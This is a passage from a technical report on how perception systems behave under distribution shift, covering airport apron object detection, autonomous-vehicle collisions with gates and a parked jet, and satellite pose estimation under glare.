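Traffic signs are common on roads but are not among the ten classes. Aircraft, boarding stairs and aircraft tractors have no close counterpart on a street. Even the classes that loosely match road vehicles differ from them in size. A cargo loader can be 16 feet (4.9 m) wide, while the widest semi-truck on the same list is 9 feet (2.7 m) wide.

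The closest labels in nuScenes for a tow bar or a wheel chock are "debris" and "pushable or pullable object". The detection task excludes both labels, so a detector could rank first without ever finding a tow bar or a wheel chock.

Familiar classes also appear under different conditions. Night scenes make up 11.6% of the labelled nuScenes frames, whereas about a third of the objects in the Linz detection test appear at night. Rain is more common in nuScenes, where it appears in 19.4% of frames, compared with under 4% of test objects at Linz. The nuScenes road data may therefore be better for finding weaknesses in rain, even for an airport vehicle. Caesar and colleagues themselves called for research on how detectors cope with other countries, other lighting and unseen object types.

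### Detection scores with different class lists

Steininger and colleagues trained YOLOv5, a widely used family of detectors, in three sizes. They repeated the training with all 43 classes, with only the 25 most frequent, and with all objects merged into 23 broader classes. These are the AP scores on the test images:

| Class list | Small detector | Medium detector | Large detector |
|---|---|---|---|
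| All 43 classes | 0.364 | 0.415 | 0.435 |
| 25 most frequent classes | 0.441 | 0.480 | 0.501 |
| 23 merged classes | 0.473 | 0.514 | 0.526 |

An AP of 0.435 is an average over ten thresholds for intersection over union, from 0.5 to 0.95, so it does not mean that the detector missed more than half of the objects. A box with an overlap of 0.62 counts as correct at three of these thresholds and as a false detection at the other seven, although a vehicle would brake for the object either way. In nuScenes, a box is correct if its centre is within a set distance of the object's centre, with limits from 0.5 to 4 m. The two scores are on different scales, so a buyer cannot subtract one from the other to measure how much harder the apron is than the road.

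The 25 most common of the 43 classes account for about 97% of the objects, which leaves 3% for the other 18. In a separate experiment, Steininger and colleagues gave a classifier cut-out pictures of single objects, so it only had to name them. It named 86.6% of the objects correctly. Averaging the share for each class, so that rare classes counted as much as common ones, gave 62.4%, and a developer could truthfully quote either figure.

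Mean AP also gives every class equal weight, but it doesn't show which classes did badly. A mean of 0.435 could come from 43 classes that all score 0.435, or from five classes in which the detector finds nothing and 38 that average 0.49. An assessor would care a great deal whether people were among those five.

Dropping the 18 rarest classes raised the best score from 0.435 to 0.501. The resulting list is the least attractive of the three for safety, because the detector is no longer trained or tested on these objects. Some of them may be dangerous to hit, since the team had included safety-relevant classes regardless of frequency.

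Merging classes keeps all the objects and raised the best score further, to 0.526. Part of the gain comes from making the task easier, since mistaking one kind of container trolley for another is no longer an error once the two form a single class. The merged class also has more training examples than either kind had alone.

For collision avoidance, the easier question is often the right one, because the vehicle has to stop for any kind of trolley. It also suits these detectors, since Steininger and colleagues found that they usually located even small objects but were more likely to misclassify them. Class-free obstacle detection goes further and doesn't classify objects at all.

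However, a merged class can hide poor detection of a rare member. If a class contains 950 baggage tractors and 50 sets of boarding stairs, a detector that finds every tractor and no stairs still has a recall of 95%. When the detailed labels already exist, the assessor can easily count misses for each of the 43 original classes, even if the detector reports only the 23 broad ones. The best grouping for safety may also differ from the one at Linz, where the team merged classes with similar meanings. An assessor would rather group objects by how the vehicle has to respond to them.

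### Night, poor images and rain

The team used the lighting and weather labels to score each condition separately. The table gives the change in AP relative to the whole test set, averaged over the three detector sizes. The last column also includes the 25-class version.

| Condition | Test objects | Change, 43 classes | Change, 23 merged classes | Change, average of all three lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
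| Day | 6,900 | +0.039 | +0.016 | +0.019 |
| Twilight | 4,500 | −0.004 | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Night | 5,600 | −0.001 | −0.003 | 0.000 |
| Sunny | 5,800 | +0.037 | +0.025 | +0.021 |
| Diffuse daylight | 5,400 | +0.027 | −0.010 | +0.006 |
| Low degradation | 13,600 | +0.002 | +0.009 | +0.004 |
| High degradation | 3,400 | +0.002 | −0.030 | −0.016 |
| Clear weather | 16,100 | +0.002 | +0.003 | +0.002 |
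| Rain | 600 | +0.058 | −0.041 | −0.001 |

The night result is based on thousands of objects and is useful evidence for Linz. Steininger and colleagues conclude from it that one model can work day and night, because the operating areas are well lit. That reason applies to Linz but would need checking at an airport with darker service roads.

The rain result is much weaker. The average change of −0.001 combines a rise of 0.058 for the full class list with falls of 0.019 and 0.041 for the other two, so it doesn't show that rain hardly matters. At the usual 17 objects per image, 600 objects come from only about 36 images, perhaps from a few drives. The rise is more likely to come from difficult classes that never appear in the rainy images, and so drop out of the average, than from rain helping the detector. Suppose a detector has an AP of 0.8 for cars and 0.1 for wheel chocks, a mean of 0.45.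 On rainy images without chocks, its mean would be 0.8 even if rain had no effect on it.

The results suggest that rain somewhat worsens the classifier's performance. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, fell by 0.101 in rain with all 43 classes and by 0.049 on average over the three lists. The dataset contains a few images of heavy rain and fog, and Steininger and colleagues say that severe weather needs more training and test data. An assessor could reasonably approve a vehicle for dry weather first and leave rain out of its operational design domain until someone has collected that data.

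"Degradation" covers too much or too little light, motion blur, wipers in front of the lens and reflections in the windshield. An image is labeled "high" if any one of these noticeably spoils it. Poor images lower the merged-class detectors' AP by about 0.03, but because the label combines all these causes, it is unclear how much of the drop is due to reflections. A driverless tractor with cameras outside the cabin would avoid windshield reflections but might have raindrops on its lenses. Even at Linz, the test results therefore apply directly only to vehicles with cameras mounted in the same way.

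### New drives and new airports

Steininger and colleagues used 68% of the data for training, 17% for choosing between versions of the model and 15% for the final test. They assigned each sequence as a whole to one of these parts. Neighbouring images from a drive are almost identical, so if they were split at random, the detector would train on near-copies of the test images and its score would partly reflect memorisation.

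Splitting by sequence prevents that, but training and test images still share the same buildings, ground markings and floodlights, and probably many of the same vehicles. The score therefore measures performance on new drives at Linz during the seasons of the recording, which is close to what matters for an automated transporter there. Steininger and colleagues likewise say they trained robust models for the airport where they recorded, but that the models "do not seamlessly generalize to different locations and novel object classes". They planned to record at other airports to find out how much extra data each one would need.

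They also suggest that accurate models may be easier to build for apron traffic than for other traffic, because apron work is closed off, controlled and repetitive. This is plausible within one airport. But repetition may also lead the detector to rely on local details, such as the colours of one handling company's vehicles, which would not help at another airport.

There are fewer independent tests than the number of labelled objects suggests. Fifteen percent of the 1,209 sequences is about 180. If a detector missed no nearby person in any of these, and the sequences count as independent trials, the upper 95% confidence limit on the share of sequences with such a miss would be 3/180, or one in 60. That would be a modest claim even for Linz, and the published AP scores do not establish it because they include no miss rate for people.

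Splitting a dataset by site instead tests the detector on places absent from its training data. *LARD 2.0* (2026), a dataset of runway images, puts about half of its airports in the training set and the rest in the test set. AIT had data from only one airport, so it could not do this.

Results from other fields suggest that the difference can be large. *Adapting Vehicle Detectors for Aerial Imagery to Unseen Domains with Weak Supervision* (2025) tested detectors of small vehicles on aerial photographs from two regions, one with mostly urban vehicles on orderly road networks and the other with sandy, rocky terrain and many off-road vehicles. In all four designs tested, detectors trained and tested in the second region scored at least 25.7% higher than detectors trained in the first and tested in the second, although the object class was the same.

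In *Towards Robust Cross-Dataset Object Detection Generalization under Domain Specificity* (2026), Chakraborty, Mitra and colleagues trained the same kind of detector on each of four benchmarks, two of street scenes and two of everyday scenes, and tested each version on the other three. Scores fell sharply even when only classes common to both benchmarks counted. Accepting labels with a similar meaning recovered a limited part of the loss. Most of the problem therefore lay in how the scenes looked, and renaming classes to match an airport's vocabulary would not solve it. Neither study includes aprons, so neither shows how far scores would drop between Linz and another airport.

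### Newer airport datasets

A limited literature search found no experiment that tested a road-trained detector on apron images, and no apron dataset with a separate test at an unfamiliar airport. Such work may exist, but an assessor cannot count on finding a published result for either comparison.

Newer datasets mostly serve other purposes. Bingol and Al-Raweshidy (2025), in *From Benchmarking to Optimisation*, combined photographs from several airports with surveillance footage and some flight simulator images. Their 1,112 images have five classes: aircraft, fuselage, wings, tail and nose. These classes are useful for preventing wingtip collisions, but a detector trained on them would not report people or baggage tractors. Because the images come from several airports, they could in principle be split by airport. The split they describe preserves the balance of classes. They compared twelve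 models on about 167 validation images because the test set of about 56 was too small for stable scores.

Bingol and Al-Raweshidy also list an apron dataset of 8,643 surveillance images that does include ground staff and equipment, but it is private. AIT's *The AirTrackSim'25 Dataset* (2025) consists of computer-generated images for airport surveillance. A simulator can produce rare scenes easily, but a score on its images is weak evidence of performance under real floodlights or on wet concrete until someone has compared the simulation with real conditions. Surveillance cameras also film the apron from above, at fixed positions, while a tractor's cameras film it from low down and in motion.

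*FOD-A* (Munyer, Huang and colleagues, 2021) is an older dataset of small objects on the ground. It contains more than 30,000 labelled examples of foreign object debris, loose items that could damage an aircraft. Its 31 categories follow guidance and research from the US Federal Aviation Administration, and its labels include environmental conditions. It could complement the Linz images, which concentrate on vehicles and other obstacles around them.

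The Linz images could also supply part of the missing evidence. WildDash's *The Apron Dataset* offers them for download only to registered and approved users because of data protection law. Linz is an unfamiliar site for a detector trained on roads or at other airports, and a developer could use the existing labels to count the detector's misses for each class. The counts would provide a measurement from one apron where there is now only a guess, but they would not show how much airports differ from each other.

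## Unseen objects in use: a parked jet, parking gates and chains

Labelled images such as those from Linz show how often a detector misses the labelled objects. Collisions in service can reveal objects that nobody thought to label, although it is often hard to tell afterwards why the vehicle failed to stop.

### The collision at Felts Field

In April 2022 a Reddit user posted a security camera video of a Tesla Model Y driving into a parked Cirrus Vision Jet, a small private jet. In a description from the magazine MotorTrend, quoted by Boing Boing (2022), the car enters the frame, drives under the jet's tail and hits it with its windshield and roof, and two people appear at about that moment. According to InsideEVs' *Watch This Tesla Model Y Self-Drive Right Into A Plane*, the car keeps moving for several more seconds and pushes the aircraft. AVweb, an aviation news site, estimates that the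 jet turned about 90 degrees.

Most of the other details come from the person who posted the video. The Verge's *A Tesla vehicle using 'Smart Summon' appears to crash* (2022) reports this person's account that the collision happened at a Cirrus event at Felts Field, an airport in Spokane, Washington, and that the car's owner had called it with Smart Summon. Smart Summon drives an empty car slowly to its owner while the owner holds down a button in a phone app. The poster was not the owner, and the airport did not answer The Verge's questions.

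Even the user's position is uncertain. MotorTrend thought one of the two people in the video was operating the car, while a news report listed in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 178* places the owner inside a nearby hangar. Car Throttle's *Watch A Tesla Model Y Crash Into A $3.5M Private Jet* says someone might have been at the wheel but calls this unlikely. None of these reports cites data from the car or an official finding on the cause.

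### Why the car may not have stopped

One possible explanation is that the software did not recognise an aircraft. Jets are an unseen class for a system developed for car parks, so a closed-set detector may have produced no detection. Checking this would require the list of classes in the 2022 software and the car's detection log, and the press had neither.

Even a detector that recognised the jet could have misjudged the space it filled. AVweb puts the tail about four feet (1.2 m) above the ground, and a Model Y is about 1.6 m tall. The ground under the tail was free, so a system that maps free ground without considering height could have planned a path under it. AVweb mentions, as speculation, a theory from Tesla forums that the sensors did not look high enough. Electrek adds that Tesla's Autopilot previously had difficulty with raised objects such as truck trailers. Trailers are common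 on roads, so that kind of failure does not require an unseen class. Some industrial laser scanners also miss overhanging objects because they scan a single horizontal plane.

Hope (2022), in *Tesla Hits Parked Jet, Spins It Around*, cites Tesla's description of Smart Summon as a beta feature for parking lots and driveways on private property. If the feature was active, the car was also outside its operational design domain, and the software either didn't check the location or didn't refuse to operate there. The intended use explains why Tesla might never have tested the feature near aircraft, but not why the car failed to stop, since car parks also have overhanging objects, such as the raised tailgate of a van.

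Electrek blames an inattentive owner because the video seems to show that there was plenty of time to react. Releasing the button stops the car, so apparently either someone kept holding it after the impact or the release took effect late.

All four explanations could be true at once, and each would need a different safeguard. A front-bumper contact sensor, a common last resort on slow vehicles, might not have helped here, because the bumper passed under the tail before the windshield hit it.

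### The investigation of Tesla's newer feature

Tesla later replaced Smart Summon with Actually Smart Summon, which has a longer range and shows live camera images in the app. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, opened an investigation into the new feature on 6 January 2025, covering about 2.6 million vehicles. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) cites one complaint and at least three media reports of cars that failed to detect posts or parked vehicles. It also lists 12 complaints about similar crashes with Smart Summon. In several cases the user had too little time to react, even by releasing the button.

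When NHTSA closed the case on 3 April 2026, it had counted 159 incidents, 97 of them crashes, and no injuries. Tesla had reported 142 of the incidents, and the other 17 came from complaints to the agency. According to NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the cars most often hit parking gates, vehicles parked next to them and short bollards. This typically happened early in a session, when the user did not have a complete view around the car in the app.

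Unseen classes can explain only part of this list. Parked cars are among the most common objects in road datasets, so a vehicle that scrapes one while leaving a parking space more likely has a blind spot or a badly planned path. A short bollard can drop out of a camera's view at close range even if the detector was trained on bollards. Gate arms are a better candidate for this explanation because they are thin, hang across the lane and move.

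In two of the crashes, snow partly or fully covered the forward-facing cameras. The software did not detect the blockage, and the cars hit unoccupied parked vehicles. Neither user stopped the car, although the app showed the obstructed view. These crashes called for a runtime monitor that stops the car when a camera is blocked; more training on parked cars would not have prevented them. Tesla improved its blockage detection with four software updates in January 2025.

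A fifth update followed on 6 February 2025, after a car did not yield to a gate arm at a garage exit. It introduced an occupancy network, which estimates which parts of the space around the car are filled. In November 2025 a sixth update added object detections from a separate neural network. NHTSA gives no crash rates from before and after these updates, so readers cannot tell from its summary how much either network helped.

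The agency closed the case because incidents were minor and rare, occurring in a fraction of 1% of millions of sessions. It adds that closing the case is not a finding that no safety defect exists. The incident count is probably too low, since some owners who scraped a bollard will not have reported it. A federal order requires manufacturers to report certain crashes, but only those on publicly accessible roads. Tesla had reported no Summon crashes under that order when the investigation opened.

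### Waymo's recall over gates and chains

Waymo's driverless taxis have hit similar obstacles, although they carry laser scanners and radar as well as cameras. In May 2024, NHTSA began investigating 22 incidents, 17 of them crashes, including collisions with gates, chains and parked vehicles (*ODI Resume*, 2024). The agency later said several involved "clearly visible objects that a competent driver would be expected to avoid", according to The Star's *US closes probe into Waymo self-driving collisions, unexpected behavior* (2025).

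Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) covers its vehicles' collisions with gates and chains. NHTSA had identified seven between December 2022 and April 2024, and Waymo told it of nine more, the last on 11 December 2024. Nobody was hurt. Waymo says it was already working on the problem when the investigation began. It released new software on 7 November 2024, and all its vehicles had it by 26 December. The May 2025 recall, which covered 1,212 vehicles, was therefore a formal step that required no further repair. According to Waymo, the new software made these collisions significantly less likely, but the report gives no rate. NHTSA closed its investigation in July 2025.

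In the recall report, Waymo attributes the collisions to how the system detected the object or how it responded, but does not say how many had each cause. A better detector helps only with detection failures. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* republishes a report of a crash in Los Angeles in July 2025, after the update. A Waymo car stopped for a closed barrier arm at the entrance to a parking lot, then moved forward at low speed and touched the arm. The car had apparently detected the arm, so the failure probably came later, in tracking it or in deciding to drive on.

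### Adding the missing classes

The most direct remedy for an unseen class is to collect pictures of it, label them and retrain the detector. If new examples also go into the test data, misses on that class count toward the tested part of the site's miss rate instead of the unseen part. This remedy is practical for gates, chains and bollards, which a large fleet passes every day.

Labelled data also improves detection greatly. *Roboflow100-VL* (Robicheaux, Popov and colleagues, 2025) assembles 100 detection datasets from fields such as industrial inspection, medicine and aerial photography, with 564 classes in total. Small conventional detectors trained on all the labelled data in each dataset averaged an AP of about 55 to 56 out of 100, while detectors of the same type trained on ten examples per class reached only about 20 to 23. A handful of labelled photographs of a belt loader is therefore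 useful, but far from enough to train a reliable detector.

Adding classes works only for objects that someone has already noticed. Waymo could learn from 16 collisions with gates and chains because none of them hurt anyone, but an airport would not accept that many collisions with aircraft to find out which objects to label.

A new class can also be too coarse. A detector that learns "aircraft" might draw one large cuboid around each jet, from nose to tail and wingtip to wingtip. That would have stopped the Tesla, but it would also stop a baggage vehicle that has to park beside the fuselage, because the cuboid includes the free space under the wings.

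### Predicting occupied space

An occupancy network divides the surroundings into small cubes, or voxels, and estimates whether each one is filled. The planner then checks the space the vehicle would pass through. With the tail 1.2 m above the ground, a car 1.6 m tall has to stop, while a flat trolley 0.5 m tall could pass underneath. Neither decision requires identifying the object as an aircraft, so this is a form of class-free obstacle detection.

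Many occupancy networks are less general than this. *O3N* (2026) and *LegoOcc++* (2026) describe most work in the field as limited to a fixed list of classes. A network that chooses one label per voxel, with "empty" among the options, can label an unfamiliar object as empty. *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction* (2025) adds out-of-distribution detection to address this, and tests it on artificial anomalies inserted into road scenes. An assessor should therefore ask whether the network was trained to separate filled from empty space for all objects, and which unfamiliar objects its developers tested it on.

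Learned occupancy also gets worse under distribution shift, because the network has to infer from pictures what is solid. *OccAny* (2026) tested such networks on data from outside their training sets. Its own network did best on SemanticKITTI, a dataset of German street scenes, with an intersection over union of 25.91%. If the predicted and true filled volumes were the same size, about 41% of each would overlap the other. The score also covers the road surface and space hidden behind objects, so it is not a miss rate for obstacles, but it is far too low to accept the method at a new site without local tests.

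Thin objects are a particular problem. A chain 1 cm thick fills about 0.2% of a voxel 20 cm wide, and across a 4 m exit it touches only about 20 voxels. In a scene with 20,000 filled voxels, a network that missed the whole chain would miss about 0.1% of them, so its score would barely change. An assessor needs a separate count of how often the vehicle stops for gates and chains.

Occupancy can't represent every hazard either. The air behind a running jet engine is unoccupied, but the vehicle still has to keep out of it.

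### Finding objects from a text description

An open-vocabulary detector learns from many images paired with text. It converts image regions and phrases into lists of numbers and reports the regions whose numbers are close to those of the phrase. An airport could type "tow bar" to detect tow bars without retraining the model.

These detectors do well on everyday objects, but their scores have been much lower elsewhere. *SAM 3* (2025), which introduces Meta's model of that name, compares AP on ODinW-13, a group of tests with mostly familiar classes, and on Roboflow100-VL:

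| Model | ODinW-13, class names only | Roboflow100-VL, class names only | Roboflow100-VL, ten examples per class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grounding DINO, small version | 49.7 | 15.7 | 33.7 |
| SAM 3 | 61.0 | 15.2 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33.7 | 11.6 | 9.8 |

SAM 3 leads Grounding DINO by more than 11 points on familiar classes but is slightly behind it on specialised ones, so the everyday benchmark would not help an airport choose between them. The two detectors improved greatly after retraining on the ten examples. Gemini, a general-purpose model, was given them only in its prompt and did slightly worse.

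Roboflow100-VL probably overstates how hard it is to detect objects on an airport apron. Robicheaux and colleagues deliberately chose classes that are hard to find by name alone, including acronyms and scientific terms, whereas "fuel truck" is plain English. In their tests, Grounding DINO's AP ranged from 2.1 on medical images to 28.2 on plants and animals.

Results from early 2026 were somewhat better. *DetPO* (Gare, Peri and colleagues, 2026) used 20 of the 100 datasets, on which Gemini 3 Pro scored 21.9 with class names alone. Automatically rewriting the text prompts, using ten examples per class, raised its best score to 26.4. Wording also matters for smaller detectors. In tests on cowpea flowers and pods, *Does Your VFM Speak Plant?* (2026) found that phrasing suited to one detector can ruin another's results.

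The length of the list of class names also matters. Tsourveloudis (2026), in *Do Open-Vocabulary Detectors Transfer to Aerial Imagery?*, tested five detectors on aerial photographs with 80 classes. The best had an F1 score of 27.6% and a reported false positive rate of 69%. Cutting the list from 80 names to an average of 3.2 improved results 15-fold. Scores from short lists can be misleading, because the few classes in front of a vehicle in service aren't known in advance.

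The results from 2025 are clearly a poor guide to what the best general-purpose models can now do. In October 2026, Roboflow's *Object Detection Benchmark* (2026), which includes classes as specialised as hot spots on solar panels, put Gemini 4 Argon at 85.1% and GPT-6.1 Terra at 84.7%. These scores count any box with an overlap of at least 0.5. Under the stricter average that the other tests use, Gemini 4 Argon still scored 68.2%. The images differ from those in Roboflow100-VL, so the scores are not directly comparable.

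Speed is still an obstacle to using these models in a vehicle. GPT-6.1 Terra took about 14 seconds per image, during which a tractor at 5 km/h travels about 20 m. Every prompt also listed the permitted labels, so someone had to think of each object beforehand. For now, the models may be more useful before approval, when time matters less. An operator could run one over months of recordings from the apron to find tow bars, hoses and chocks, then have people check and label the results to train a faster detector.

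### From car parks to an airfield

Whether the incident rate in car parks is low depends on the unit of exposure. NHTSA does not give the exact number of Summon sessions. If there were two million, the 97 crashes amount to one in about 20,600 sessions, which is rare for a car owner. But if a session covers 50 m, a driverless baggage tractor that travels 50 km a day drives the equivalent of 1,000 sessions daily. At the same rate per metre, it would crash about every three weeks, or about every three and a half months if there were ten million sessions.

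The Summon rate also reflects users who stopped their cars in time, and an unwatched tractor would have no one to do that. A slow collision with a bollard scrapes a car's paint, but a collision with a Vision Jet could damage an aircraft priced at 2 to 3.5 million dollars in press estimates, and unnoticed damage could endanger the next flight.

Most importantly, the car park sessions contain almost no aircraft, so Bishop and Povyakalo's reasoning implies that millions of successful trips among parked cars put no useful upper limit on how often the same software would hit a jet.

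For an airfield, the failures are more useful than the rate because they suggest what to test. Hoses and cables are thin like chains, wheel chocks are low like short bollards, and wingtips overhang free ground like the tail at Felts Field. A developer could test the overhanging case without risking an aircraft by hanging a foam copy of a tail at 1.2 m. If the vehicle stopped in all of 300 independent approaches, with angles and lighting representative of the site, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate would be about one per 100 approaches to that shape.

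## Lighting and reflective surfaces in satellite images

A perception system can fail even on an object it has learned in detail, because lighting and surface finish change how the object looks. Satellite images show this effect almost in isolation. Before a spacecraft can repair a satellite or remove it from orbit, it must determine the satellite's pose, meaning its position and orientation. A single camera is a lightweight and cheap sensor for this. Engineers often know the satellite's exact shape but rarely have photographs of it in orbit, so they train the perception system on computer-generated images.

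The correct pose does not depend on the lighting, so a change in lighting is covariate shift. Reweighting the test results cannot correct for it, because the computer-generated images contain no real glare to weight more heavily.

### Glints, saturation and black shadow

A matt surface looks about equally bright from every direction, whereas smooth metal and glass reflect sunlight like a mirror. The Sun appears only half a degree wide from near the Earth, so a flat solar panel reflects a narrow beam. The panel looks dark until it reaches the right angle, and then it flashes. Turning it by 1° swings the beam by 2°, so a glint on a tumbling satellite can come and go within a few images. The metal foil that insulates many satellites is crinkled into small facets at many angles, so some facet nearly always reflects the Sun into the camera. The pattern of bright spots changes with every small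 rotation.

These glints are far brighter than anything around them. Compared with a white matt surface facing the Sun, a mirror-like surface that reflects a fraction R of the light is brighter by a factor of

π × R / Ω

where Ω, the patch of sky that the Sun covers, is about 0.000068 steradians. For glass that reflects only 4% of the light, the factor is about 1,850. In an image with 256 brightness levels, an exposure short enough to record this glint would turn the white surface black. An exposure suited to the white surface would saturate the glint's pixels, which means that they reach their maximum value and record no detail. Light scattered inside the lens also spreads a glow over neighbouring parts of the image.

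On Earth, air scatters sunlight onto the shaded side of an object. Church and Nikolian (2026) explain in *Vision Foundation Models with Synthetic-Only Training for Monocular Spacecraft Pose Estimation* that without air, shadows are pitch black except when sunlight reflected from the Earth softens them. These dark shadows hide part of the satellite in the image, and the edge of a shadow can look like an edge of the satellite.

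Most of the accurate methods use a network to find known points on the satellite, such as corners and antenna tips. A geometric calculation called Perspective-n-Point then finds the pose that best fits them. If glare or shadow hides some of the points on a nearly symmetric satellite, the network may mirror the others and produce a pose that is almost back to front, which Church and Nikolian call a flip.

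### The SPEED+ dataset

*SPEED+* (Park, Märtens and colleagues, 2021) introduces a dataset for measuring the gap between computer-generated and real images. The target is Tango, a small satellite from the PRISMA mission. The dataset has 59,960 computer-generated images, 47,966 for training and 11,994 for validation.

For the test images, the team photographed a half-scale model of Tango in a darkened room at Stanford University. One robot arm held the model and another held the camera, and the arms' positions gave the model's true pose relative to the camera in each image. In 6,740 images, light boxes with diffusing plates imitated sunlight reflected from the Earth. In the other 2,791, an arc lamp with a curved mirror imitated direct sunlight as strong as it is in space.

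Park and colleagues trained three networks only on the computer-generated images. The table gives the average rotation error, the angle between the estimated and true orientation.

| Network | Computer-generated images | Light boxes | Sun lamp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft Pose Network | 7.8° | 65.1° | 93.0° |
| Keypoint Regression Network | 3.7° | 44.5° | 81.0° |
| HigherHRNet | 1.5° | 34.7° | 47.8° |

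Random guesses would be off by 126.5° on average. HigherHRNet is off by 48° under the lamp, but a developer who tested it only on computer-generated images would have reported an error of 1.5°.

Moving from computer graphics to the laboratory changes both the surfaces and the light. Legrand, Detry and De Vleeschouwer (2026) come closer to isolating the effect of the light in *CAD-Free Learning of Spacecraft Pose Estimators via NeRF-Based Augmentations*. They generated new views from 400 laboratory photographs of the same model under diffuse light and trained a network on the result. Its error was 7.6° on other photographs taken under diffuse light and 25.6° on photographs taken under the sun lamp. Both tests used the same model and laboratory, so most of the difference probably comes from the light.

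Images with glare can still contain the information that a network needs. When Park and colleagues trained the Keypoint Regression Network on sun-lamp images and tested it on other sun-lamp images, its error was only 5.3°, slightly less than the 6.2° in the same experiment with light boxes. Most of the 81° error therefore came from the network's unfamiliarity with sun-lamp images.

The dataset leaves out the worst glare. The team took 3,000 photographs under the lamp and removed 209, some because the reflection was so strong that a person could not estimate the pose, and others because the image editing had failed. If a camera in orbit met such conditions equally often and every such image led to a failure, the failure rate would be 7% before counting errors on the published images.

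### The 2021 competition

The European Space Agency (ESA) and Stanford ran a competition using SPEED+ from October 2021 to March 2022. According to *Satellite Pose Estimation Competition 2021*, 36 teams took part. They received the computer-generated images with the correct poses and the laboratory images without them.

The team TangoUnchained won the light-box category with average errors of 3.19° in orientation and 10.5 cm in position. Another team, lava1302, won the sun-lamp category with 2.73° and 6.5 cm. The best method depended on the light, since lava1302's orientation error was 6.66° with light boxes and TangoUnchained's was 4.30° under the lamp. An orientation error of 3° displaces a grasping point one metre from the satellite's centre by about 5 cm.

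Most teams did far worse. In ESA's sun-lamp ranking, only five teams had an average error below 20°. Twelve had average errors between 123° and 127°, about the same as random guessing, although several of these teams had submitted only once.

The top three teams all used the unlabelled laboratory images in training. The rules allowed this, but ESA's *Pose Estimation 2021* (2021) acknowledges that mission developers would not normally have such images before launch. The winning scores therefore show how well a network can adapt to images available during training, which is easier than handling images it first receives in orbit.

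### Results since the competition

Later methods reached lower errors without training on laboratory images. The table uses figures from Church and Nikolian and from *FastPose-ViT* (2025).

| Method | Year | Trained on laboratory images | Light boxes | Sun lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TangoUnchained | 2022 | Yes | 3.19° | 4.30° |
| lava1302 | 2022 | Yes | 6.66° | 2.73° |
| EagerNet | 2023 | No | 1.75° | 2.66° |
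| SPNv3, largest version | 2024 | No | 2.03° | 3.40° |
| FastPose-ViT | 2025 | No | 12.26° | 18.28° |
| Church and Nikolian | 2026 | No | 1.17° | 1.56° |

FastPose-ViT estimates the pose without first locating points, and its errors are several times larger than EagerNet's. Church and Nikolian kept the usual points but replaced the network that locates them with DINOv3, a large model that Meta had trained on general images. They adapted a small part of it to the computer-generated pictures of Tango. Adding only a new output stage to an unchanged DINOv3 worked badly, with flips in 29% of sun-lamp images.

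The best version failed on 13 of the 9,531 laboratory images, many of them nearly black or saturated with glare. Six of the failures were among the 2,791 sun-lamp images. If the sun-lamp images are a random, independent sample of the conditions in service, the upper 95% confidence limit on the failure rate is about 0.42%, or one failure in 240 images.

The result is somewhat optimistic because Church and Nikolian cropped each image around the satellite's true position, which excludes errors in finding the satellite, and compared settings on the test images. As a check, they chose the final settings for a simpler version using half of the images and tested it on the other half, where it still achieved 1.22° and 1.52°.

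*DOPER* (Hadfield, Degirmenci and Tremblay, 2026) tested a complete system that finds the satellite itself. The score is the rotation error in radians plus the position error as a fraction of distance. After adapting to the unlabelled test images, the system scored 0.047 with light boxes and 0.058 under the lamp. EagerNet scored 0.039 and 0.059 without using such images, so progress over three years looks much smaller for complete systems.

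### Remedies and the images they need

Randomised rendering varies the lighting, materials and backgrounds of computer-generated images so widely that a real photograph looks like one more variation. The method requires no photographs of the target, but it assumes the variations cover what the camera will encounter. Hadfield and colleagues added 10,000 images with random directional light and lens flare and cut the sun-lamp score from 0.202 to 0.103. Legrand and colleagues randomised colours and lighting in existing computer-generated images and reduced the sun-lamp error from 14.6° to 9.0°.

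Style augmentation randomly changes the textures in the training images so that the network relies more on shape. It needs no target images. Park and D'Amico (2024), in *Bridging the Domain Gap for Flight-Ready Spaceborne Vision*, found that it reduced a small network's error on sun-lamp images from 13.2° to 9.8°. The error on computer-generated images rose slightly, from 0.64° to 0.69°, so a developer who chose by that figure would have rejected the version that did better on sun-lamp images.

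Park and D'Amico point out that randomisation gives little assurance about performance in orbit. Randomisation can also depend indirectly on the test data. EagerNet never trained on the laboratory photographs, but its developers designed some of the image changes with those photographs in mind. Developers would not have that guidance for a new satellite.

Adaptation uses unlabelled images from the new setting. In one version, a second network is trained to distinguish computer-generated images from laboratory ones, while the pose network learns to make its outputs for the two indistinguishable. *Spacecraft Pose Estimation Based on Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2022) describes another version, in which the pose network's most reliable estimates become labels for further training. Hadfield and colleagues repeated a related process over several rounds, and gross failures fell from 461 to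 14 with light boxes and from 153 to 2 under the lamp. Self-training relies on the first estimates being mostly right, since the network can otherwise learn to repeat its own mistakes.

Both versions assume that the images exist before training ends. For a satellite that no camera has visited, they become available only during the approach. *Robust Multi-Task Learning and Online Refinement for Spacecraft Pose Estimation* (2022) therefore trains a network on computer-generated images first and refines it once real ones arrive. In a later version, the navigation software tracks the target over time, and the software's pose estimates serve as labels. Park and D'Amico note that the tracking has to settle before these labels are accurate enough. Refinement also complicates acceptance, because the network that completes the approach is no longer the one that engineers tested on the ground.

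### Laboratory images as a stand-in for orbit

ESA calls the laboratory images a "weaker surrogate" for images from space. The lamp's brightness is realistic, and the photographs show the satellite from all directions. But the model satellite has flat black imitation thermal blankets and solar cells printed on vinyl. Park and D'Amico say that its materials and surfaces differ from the real satellite's, and that it is hard to predict how cameras and targets will age in space. Tests on such a model would probably understate the glare from a target wrapped in shiny foil. The photographs also cover distances only up to 10 m.

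The available comparison with real flight uses 25 images of Tango that its companion spacecraft took during the PRISMA mission. In 2021, Park and colleagues found that the Keypoint Regression Network's errors were distributed similarly on these and on the laboratory images, and concluded that the laboratory was a viable substitute. The later experiments by Park and D'Amico are less reassuring:

| Network | Light boxes | Sun lamp | 25 flight images |
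|---|---|---|---|
| Small SPNv3-type network, basic image changes | 6.5° | 13.2° | 36.5° |
| Same network with style augmentation | 6.2° | 9.8° | 2.4° |
| HRFormer-S | 6.8° | 10.6° | 37.9° |
| MobileViTv2-150 | 7.9° | 10.2° | 1.9° |

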